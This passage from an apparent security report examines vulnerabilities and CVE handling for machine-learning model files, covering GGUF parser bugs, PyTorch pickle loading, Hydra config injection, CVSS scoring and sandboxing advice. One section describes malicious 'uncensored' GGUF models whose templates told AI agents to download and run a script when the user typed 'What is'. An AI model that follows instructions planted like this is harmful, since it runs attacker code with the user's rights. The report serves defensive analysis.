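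The six flaws in the May 2026 advisory on the oss-security mailing list are much more relevant, because all of them were in llama.cpp's GGUF readers, where a crafted model is the natural way to attack. The advisory gives no CVE numbers for them. Its author found and published them on the same day, 15 May, so the developers probably had no warning.

The author rated one flaw critical and called it a "CVE Candidate". GGUF has an alignment setting, and each table of weights must start at a multiple of it. The code that reads the file checked that the setting was a power of two but set no upper limit. On a 32-bit system, a huge value could make the arithmetic overflow, and the program could then jump to the wrong place in the file and read outside its memory. The "critical" rating seems too high, since few people run language models on 32-bit systems.

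Another flaw shows how two readers of the same format can differ. The C++ reader refuses a table with more than four dimensions, but the Python reader had no such check. A file could state the highest number that fits in the field:

- stated dimensions: 4,294,967,295
- size at 8 bytes each: about 34 billion bytes

The Python reader would then try to read all of that, about 32 GiB according to the advisory. This could stop a tool that converts or inspects models, but the advisory doesn't suggest that it lets anyone take control.

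A third flaw also concerns memory use. The file reader accepted pieces of text up to a gigabyte long, and lists of about a billion of them, which could theoretically total an exabyte. The other three flaws, which the author rated medium, are missing checks on number types and a possible division by zero.

By the test above, the alignment flaw deserves a CVE number if someone can show the bad read on a system people use. The two memory-exhaustion flaws are much weaker candidates. But all six flaws pose a practical problem for a Linux distribution, because without CVE numbers its staff have to refer to something like "V-03 in the message of 15 May". None of the short descriptions on Debian's list clearly matches any of the six.

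Once the flaws were public, the rules allowed a Root to decide the matter within days if the first CNA refused. The advisory doesn't mention a request to any CNA.

### PyTorch's function crashes

In 2025 PyTorch received several CVEs for crashes in single functions. GitLab lists eight for version 2.6.0. Five involve memory corruption, two are plain crashes and one involves an incorrectly initialized value. The descriptions of all five memory bugs use the word "critical", although exploiting four of them requires local access to the machine.

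Most of these functions do ordinary calculations. For example, `lstm_cell` performs one step of a network that processes sequences, and `ctc_loss` measures errors in tasks such as speech recognition. PyTorch fails when someone calls one of these functions with unusual values. As with the fuzzing results for TensorFlow, this proves that a bug exists but not that an attacker gains anything. The descriptions don't name an application that passes its users' data straight to the function.

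One of the eight, CVE-2025-2953, is tagged as disputed. It concerns `mkldnn_max_pool2d`, which picks the largest value from each small block of an image. VulDB's *PyTorch 2.6.0+cu124 torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d denial of service* explains the dispute by citing PyTorch's security policy, which warns about unknown models. This is an odd reason, since calling the function doesn't require a model file. The better objection is that an attacker who can call the function can already run code.

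According to its dispute page, VulDB adds a tag when a dispute is reasonable and revokes an entry only when it is entirely wrong. Others therefore still had to assess the tagged entry. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-2953* (2025) still listed one release as "Needs evaluation" months after publication. NVD's *CVE-2025-2953 Detail* shows "Disputed" near the top, but GitLab's list repeats the description and leaves out the doubt.

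Another PyTorch report, about the RPC framework, had a different outcome. The framework lets several computers work together by running functions on one another. The reporter pointed out that a malicious message could run code on PyTorch 2.3.1 and earlier. The advisory's publishers later withdrew it because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". They were right if the framework's purpose is to run whatever functions the other computers send, much like TensorFlow's `tf.train.Server`.

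llama.cpp has an RPC feature too, but the outcome was the opposite. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes how anyone who could connect to it could read and write the program's memory, because the code skipped its size checks for certain messages. llama.cpp's RPC server is meant to receive tables of numbers and calculations to do with them, so the attacker gained something that the feature was never supposed to offer. The developers fixed it. Both reports involved a stranger running code over a network, and the difference was whether the software already allowed this by design.

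### How a crash becomes a 7.8

Even people who agree that a bug deserves a CVE may disagree about its score. CVSS 3.1 calculates the score from two parts. One measures how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, the other how much damage results. When the damage stays within what the vulnerable program can already access, the formulas are:

- ease of attack = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user action
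- damage = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a serious loss, 0.22 for a small one and 0 for none. The standard also fixes the other values. For example, the route is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.55 for a local one, and the last factor is 0.85 if the attack needs no user action and 0.62 if it does.

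Suppose a user opens a crafted GGUF file on a laptop and the attacker takes full control:

- ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835
- damage: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.873
- total: 7.708, which the standard rounds up to 7.8

If the same file only crashes the program, the damage score falls to 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and the total is 5.430, which rounds up to 5.5. If the attacker can reach the program over a network without anyone having to open anything, the ease-of-attack score rises to 3.887, and a flaw that gives full control scores 9.8.

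| How the attack arrives | Crash only | Full control |
|---|---|---|
| A local user opens a file | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Over a network, and a user has to act | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Over a network, with no user action | 7.5 | 9.8 |

The choice between the first two rows is not obvious for a downloaded model. The GGUF overflow CVE-2026-27940 scores 7.8 because both GitHub and the US standards institute NIST treated opening the file as a local attack, according to Enginsight's CVE database. PyTorch's CVE-2026-24747 scores 8.8 because it was rated as a network attack, although the victim may have done the same thing.

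The bigger choice is between the two columns. Anyone who scores a memory bug at 7.8 is assuming that a crash can become full control, often before anybody has shown it. This is a sensible precaution for a buffer overflow in which the attacker chooses the bytes. The same assumption would be wrong for the Android crash CVE-2026-70639, so INCIBE lists it at 5.5. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30979* (2026), a May notice of an unpublished llama.cpp flaw, also gives a score of 5.5, based on the assumption that a user acts and the program only crashes.

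Other records have severity scores based on assumptions that don't fit their descriptions. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) describes how a file can make an internal check fail in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, which normally stops the program. The record's score of 7.5 is based on a serious leak of secrets over a network and no loss of availability. A crash caused by a file that a user opens would score 5.5.

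VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) scores the bug as a local attack that needs a user's help and gives the attacker full control. In fact, anyone who can send the server a web request can crash it or disrupt how it chooses words. These errors roughly cancel out, since the recorded score is 7.8 and a plain crash over a network would score 7.5.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) scores the saved-state flaw 6.5, based on an attack over a network with no special access. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* notes that the attacker first needs permission to write to a folder on the server. If the attacker has an ordinary account there, the same damage scores 4.4.

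The disputed PyTorch crash also has two scores. OSV's *CVE-2025-2953* gives it 5.5, assuming an attacker with an account on the machine. A crash caused by a victim opening a file would get the same score, but only because the standard uses the same two numbers, 0.62 and 0.85, in the opposite order. Ubuntu gives it 3.3, which is the formula's result if the crash counts as a small loss of availability.

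The severity score for a bug triggered by a crafted file can also depend on how people use the program. Ollama, which uses llama.cpp, often runs as a server. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks* (2026) describes a flaw in how Ollama handles GGUF files, with a score of 9.1. An attacker can exploit it remotely without logging in or persuading a user to open anything. A maintainer thinking of a laptop user and a researcher thinking of a public server can therefore rate the same parser bug differently and both be right.

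Whoever writes the record chooses between these assumptions. When llama.cpp's maintainers handled CVE-2026-27940 themselves through GitHub, the score fitted the bug. When they closed Cyera's reports, VulnCheck wrote the records, and at least one has a score that contradicts its description. Refusing to assign a CVE number saves the maintainers some work at first, but an outsider can still publish one, and contesting a bad record may take longer than writing a good one. For memory corruption in a GGUF reader, they would probably do better to assign the number themselves. For a crash that only closes an app, they could reasonably just fix the bug, as SQLite's developers do.

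## What the policies leave to people who download models

CVEs mostly reach people whose job is to track them. Someone who downloads a model at home may see only the name of a setting, a label on a web page or an error message. Whether that is enough to warn them depends on what they think it means.

### What users believe

Digregorio and colleagues recruited people for a survey through social media and by contacting professionals directly. They did not reveal that the study was about security, because that might have prompted people to worry about it. Sixty-two people finished the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Participants looked at four short Python scripts that load a shared model, rated their comfort with each out of 10, and explained any discomfort.

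| Setting in the script | Average comfort | People worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 |

In addition, 39 of the 53 said that a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable.

Some of this comfort is justified, since both settings block the simplest attacks. But respondents felt most comfortable with Keras's safe mode, which the same researchers had broken in three ways. The settings' names probably affected the answers. Both `safe_mode=False` and `weights_only=False` can let a file run any command, yet far fewer people worried about the PyTorch setting, whose name doesn't mention safety. The researchers suggest another reason for the smaller change with PyTorch. In its restricted mode, users have to get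 the model's code separately, which is itself a risk, and respondents may have recognized this.

Knowledge of security made a difference too. Of the 53, nine worked mainly in cybersecurity, and four of those nine still worried about code execution with safe mode on, compared with only four of the other 44.

The survey had only 53 respondents, and the researchers call its results indicative, not representative. Their statistical tests suggest that the changes in comfort were not due to chance, but can't show that the respondents resemble other users. Respondents also rated scripts they had no particular need to run, and someone who has just waited an hour for a download may be less cautious.

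### A pickle checkpoint

Suppose a birdwatcher finds a file, `birds.pt`, that a stranger uploaded to the Hugging Face Hub. If the file is malicious, it may be able to run any command the birdwatcher could, before PyTorch has loaded the weights.

The hub's pickle scan would highlight a well-known function for running system commands, but the file's page might look normal if the attacker chose a function the scanner doesn't recognize.

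The birdwatcher then runs `torch.load("birds.pt")`. In PyTorch 2.5, the malicious command runs. In version 2.10 or later, loading stops with an error, because the restricted mode is the default and the maintainers have fixed the two known flaws in it. They treat such flaws as vulnerabilities, but they promise no protection to a user who responds to the error by setting `weights_only=False`.

Updating PyTorch and keeping the default therefore reduces the risk most. Downloading the same weights as safetensors, if the repository offers them, is better still.

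The birdwatcher may also use a library that calls `torch.load` for them. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in one such library, Transformers4Rec, which NVIDIA makes for building recommendation systems. Its function for restoring a saved model called `torch.load` without choosing a mode, so the protection depended on the user's version of PyTorch. Malicious code in a checkpoint got the same rights as the program that loaded it. Companies often give such programs more rights than an ordinary user has, so an attacker could take control of the whole machine. NVIDIA fixed the library by limiting which classes a checkpoint can use.

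### A GGUF file for a desktop application

A user who downloads a GGUF file for LM Studio, a desktop program for chatting with language models, loads it through llama.cpp. The file contains no program for llama.cpp to run, so an attacker needs either a bug in the software that reads it or a model whose output persuades the user to do something harmful.

llama.cpp's maintainers advise using a sandbox and exclude untrusted models from their written definition of a vulnerability, although they have often fixed parser bugs anyway. The LM Studio user has probably never seen that policy. A scan may not help much either, since scanners raised no alert on the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026.

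Those models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning they would answer questions other models refuse. According to ThreatRoundup, three of them gave AI agents instructions to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". An update to LM Studio would not have stopped this, because nothing in the runtime was broken.

The user therefore needs to guard against both parser bugs and malicious templates. Updating LM Studio protects against known parser bugs once its developers have included the fixes. Stopping the model from running commands without permission, and being suspicious of any command it suggests, helps against a malicious template.

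Hugging Face has disabled these models. But as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out, anyone who had already downloaded one still has the file.

### A safetensors model with Python code

A third user wants to try a model with a new design. Its repository contains weights in safetensors format, a config.json file and two Python files, so the transformers library will not load the model until the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code in the Python files then runs with all of the user's permissions.

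The malicious models that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 worked this way. According to ThreatRoundup, the first was called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", as if it were a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.2. That name should have made people suspicious. The transformers library already contains the code for Llama models, so a retrained one should rarely need its own code.

Hugging Face's developers promise only that the repository's code won't run while the setting is off. A scan may find nothing, as happened with the second model from the same account.

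The most effective precaution is to leave the setting off and choose a model whose design the library already supports. A user who needs an unsupported one could read the Python files first, but most people can't reliably spot malicious code and would do better to use a sandbox.

### When settings become code

A repository can also be dangerous without any Python files, if the library that opens it treats the model's settings as instructions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in three libraries:

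| Library | Developers | Where the dangerous settings could be | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | A settings file packed together with the weights | Version 2.3.2, CVE-2025-23304 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | config.json, next to the safetensors file | 31 July 2025, CVE-2026-22584 |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | config.json or the safetensors file itself | June 2025 |

All three libraries used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds Python objects from a written description, much as Keras does from its config.json. Their developers meant to use it only to build parts of their own models. But Hydra also accepts the names of ordinary functions, including ones that run code, so a crafted settings file could do the same harm as a malicious pickle.

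FlexTok could read a model's settings from plain-text notes in the header of a safetensors file. The safetensors reader correctly returned the text without running anything, but FlexTok then passed it to Hydra. A safetensors file with no Python code beside it could therefore take over the computer.

Hydra's developers responded with a list of forbidden functions. Unit 42 found the list easy to get around, because Python often makes the same function available under several names. NVIDIA's fix for NeMo is stronger because it checks the name against a list of permitted packages, then checks what the name refers to before using it.

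Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws by December 2025, although the NeMo flaw had existed since at least 2020. Nothing in the libraries indicated that users should open only trusted files, so even someone who read all the documentation would not have known about the danger. Hugging Face didn't flag such files or make their settings easy to inspect, although it does this for the imports in a pickle file.

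In October 2025 Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on the hub, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Many of those may use it safely. But checking only the file format is not enough, because the same file can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. For example, a flaw let a GGUF chat template run code in llama-cpp-python, but not in llama.cpp itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) scores that flaw 9.6.

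JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) draws a stricter conclusion from similar flaws and advises people never to load untrusted models, even in safetensors format. Few users of a model hub could follow this advice. It also treats a simple reader that might have an unknown bug much like unrestricted pickle, which is known to be able to run code. It is more practical to open a stranger's file with the simplest program that can use it, and to be wary of little-known libraries that support only one family of models.

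### What each precaution misses

How much a precaution helps depends on the download:

| Precaution | Pickle checkpoint | GGUF file | Safetensors with Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer format | Helps most | Already in use | Doesn't cover the code |
| Current software | Gives a safer default and fixes | Fixes known parser bugs | Helps little once the user allows the code |
| Checksum | Detects a changed file | Detects a changed file | Must cover the Python files too |
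| Known publisher | Makes malice less likely | Makes malice less likely | Makes malice less likely |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

A safer format removes the code that runs by design, but it doesn't remove bugs in the program that reads the file. Keeping that program up to date fixes only the bugs that somebody has found and reported.

A checksum is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single byte produces a completely different fingerprint. llama.cpp's maintainers advise people who can't isolate their models to compare the checksum of each download with a "known-good value". The comparison reveals a damaged download or a swapped file. It doesn't show that the original was harmless, and it proves little if the value comes from the same place as the file, as it did in ONNX's download function.

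On 29 November 2026 KIberblick checked the copy of one malicious GGUF model that was still on Ollama. Its checksum matched that of the file Düzgün had analysed, which proved that the two files were the same. A user who compared the two checksums without knowing that the file was malicious would have found nothing wrong.

Keeping to one version of a model has a similar limit. The attacker behind the two models with a hidden Windows program added the trigger on 26 November. Anyone who had downloaded one of them before then and ignored the update avoided the trigger but still had the hidden program on their disk.

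A known publisher has a reputation to lose and is easier to hold responsible, but an attacker can imitate a well-known name or break into a real account. People also often want a version that the original publisher doesn't offer, such as one compressed to fit on a laptop, and strangers make many of these. Unit 42 points out that an attacker could modify a popular model, claim to have improved it and add malicious settings. Girnus recommends digital signatures, which can show that a file comes from a particular publisher, but not that a stranger's file is safe.

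### What a sandbox isolates

A container gives a program its own view of the computer's files, running programs and network. It still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a bug in the kernel can let malicious code out. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually harder to escape, but it uses more memory and takes more work to set up.

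A container does not protect what the user connects to it. Someone who shares their home folder with a container because the model is stored there also shares their documents. If the container can reach the internet, a malicious pickle file can send those documents away without escaping the container. It is much safer to share only the model's folder, as read-only, and to turn off the container's network access.

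JFrog notes that data scientists often keep the login details for their company's model collection on the computer where they work. If those details are inside the container, an attacker can use them to tamper with models in the collection that colleagues will load.

Large language models are often too slow without a graphics processor (GPU), but giving a sandbox access to one weakens its isolation. A container normally uses the main system's GPU driver, which is large, complicated and has extensive rights, so a bug in the driver may let code escape the container. A virtual machine can have a graphics card to itself, but programs outside it then usually can't use that card. llama.cpp's maintainers also warn that programs sharing a GPU may be able to get information about each other's data.

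For a pickle checkpoint, the user can avoid this problem by extracting the weights to a new file in a sandbox without a GPU, then using only that file outside the sandbox. This helps much less with a GGUF file that exploits a parser bug, since a plain copy would trigger the same bug outside the sandbox.

### When an application contains the runtime

The developers of LM Studio and similar programs decide which version of llama.cpp their users get, how the program loads models and whether it does so in a sandbox. Users control almost none of this, so the developers are best placed to follow the llama.cpp maintainers' advice to run untrusted models in a sandbox.

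Some developers pass the warning on instead. AiBrow is a browser extension that uses llama.cpp, and much of its security policy repeats llama.cpp's. AiBrow's developers write that none of the topics in their advice on secure use count as vulnerabilities in AiBrow or in its use of llama.cpp. They refer people who find flaws in llama.cpp to that project's policy. A user harmed by a crafted model could therefore find that both policies exclude the problem.

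This division of labour is reasonable for reporting bugs, since llama.cpp's maintainers have to fix their own code, but it is less reasonable for assigning responsibility. Someone who installs a browser extension can hardly put its runtime in a virtual machine, while the extension's developers could run the code that reads model files in a separate process with few permissions.

Developers also need to know when to update. In early 2026 a researcher at Cyera reported a serious flaw in how Ollama reads GGUF files. According to the timeline in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama's maintainers had a proposed fix by 25 February, 23 days after the report, and asked the researcher to request a CVE number. The next day the researcher warned them that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless it was marked as a security fix. The researcher asked MITRE for a number on 2 March, got no result,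 and in late April turned to Echo, another organization that assigns CVE numbers. The CVE came out on 1 May, more than two months after the proposed fix.

The delay may not have harmed people who install every update promptly. It affected those who wait for a security notice, as many companies do, and developers who build Ollama into their own products. Meanwhile, attackers could study the public code change and work out what it fixed.

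Even a published CVE can be hard to match to a program. Debian rates the GGUF overflow CVE-2025-53630 "unimportant" for its llama.cpp package, although its developers had called the bug "grave". This is probably because Debian's llama.cpp uses the separate GGML package, which contained the faulty code. An administrator who checked only the llama.cpp version would have checked the wrong package.

### Services that accept strangers' files

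A company that converts, tests or runs models for its customers is in a harder position than any of the three users above. It can't accept files only from known publishers, because anyone can become a customer. Nobody looks at a file before the software opens it, and an attacker can keep uploading variations until one works.

An attacker could exploit the Ollama flaw with a GGUF file that greatly overstated the size of a table of weights. When Ollama converted the model to another number format, it read past the end of the data and copied whatever was next in memory into the new model file. Cyera found that this could include other users' conversations and the server's secret keys, and that an attacker could then retrieve the file. On a computer with one user, the same flaw would mostly have copied that person's own data into a file on their own disk.

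Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. It wrote that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the default is to accept only local ones. If OSV is right, many of the people running those servers opened them to the network themselves, perhaps without realising that Ollama doesn't ask for a password.

Most of the policies offer little help to a service that loads models uploaded by its customers. TensorFlow's and llama.cpp's maintainers make the operator responsible for keeping customers apart, and ONNX's promise of memory safety doesn't cover files that use up memory or time. The operator therefore has to assume that some uploaded file will eventually defeat the loader. The safest arrangement is to accept only formats that store data and no code, and to open each file in a new virtual machine that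 holds no passwords and no other customer's data. The operator can limit the machine's memory and running time, and delete it afterwards. This costs more than keeping one server running for everyone, especially if each machine needs a GPU.
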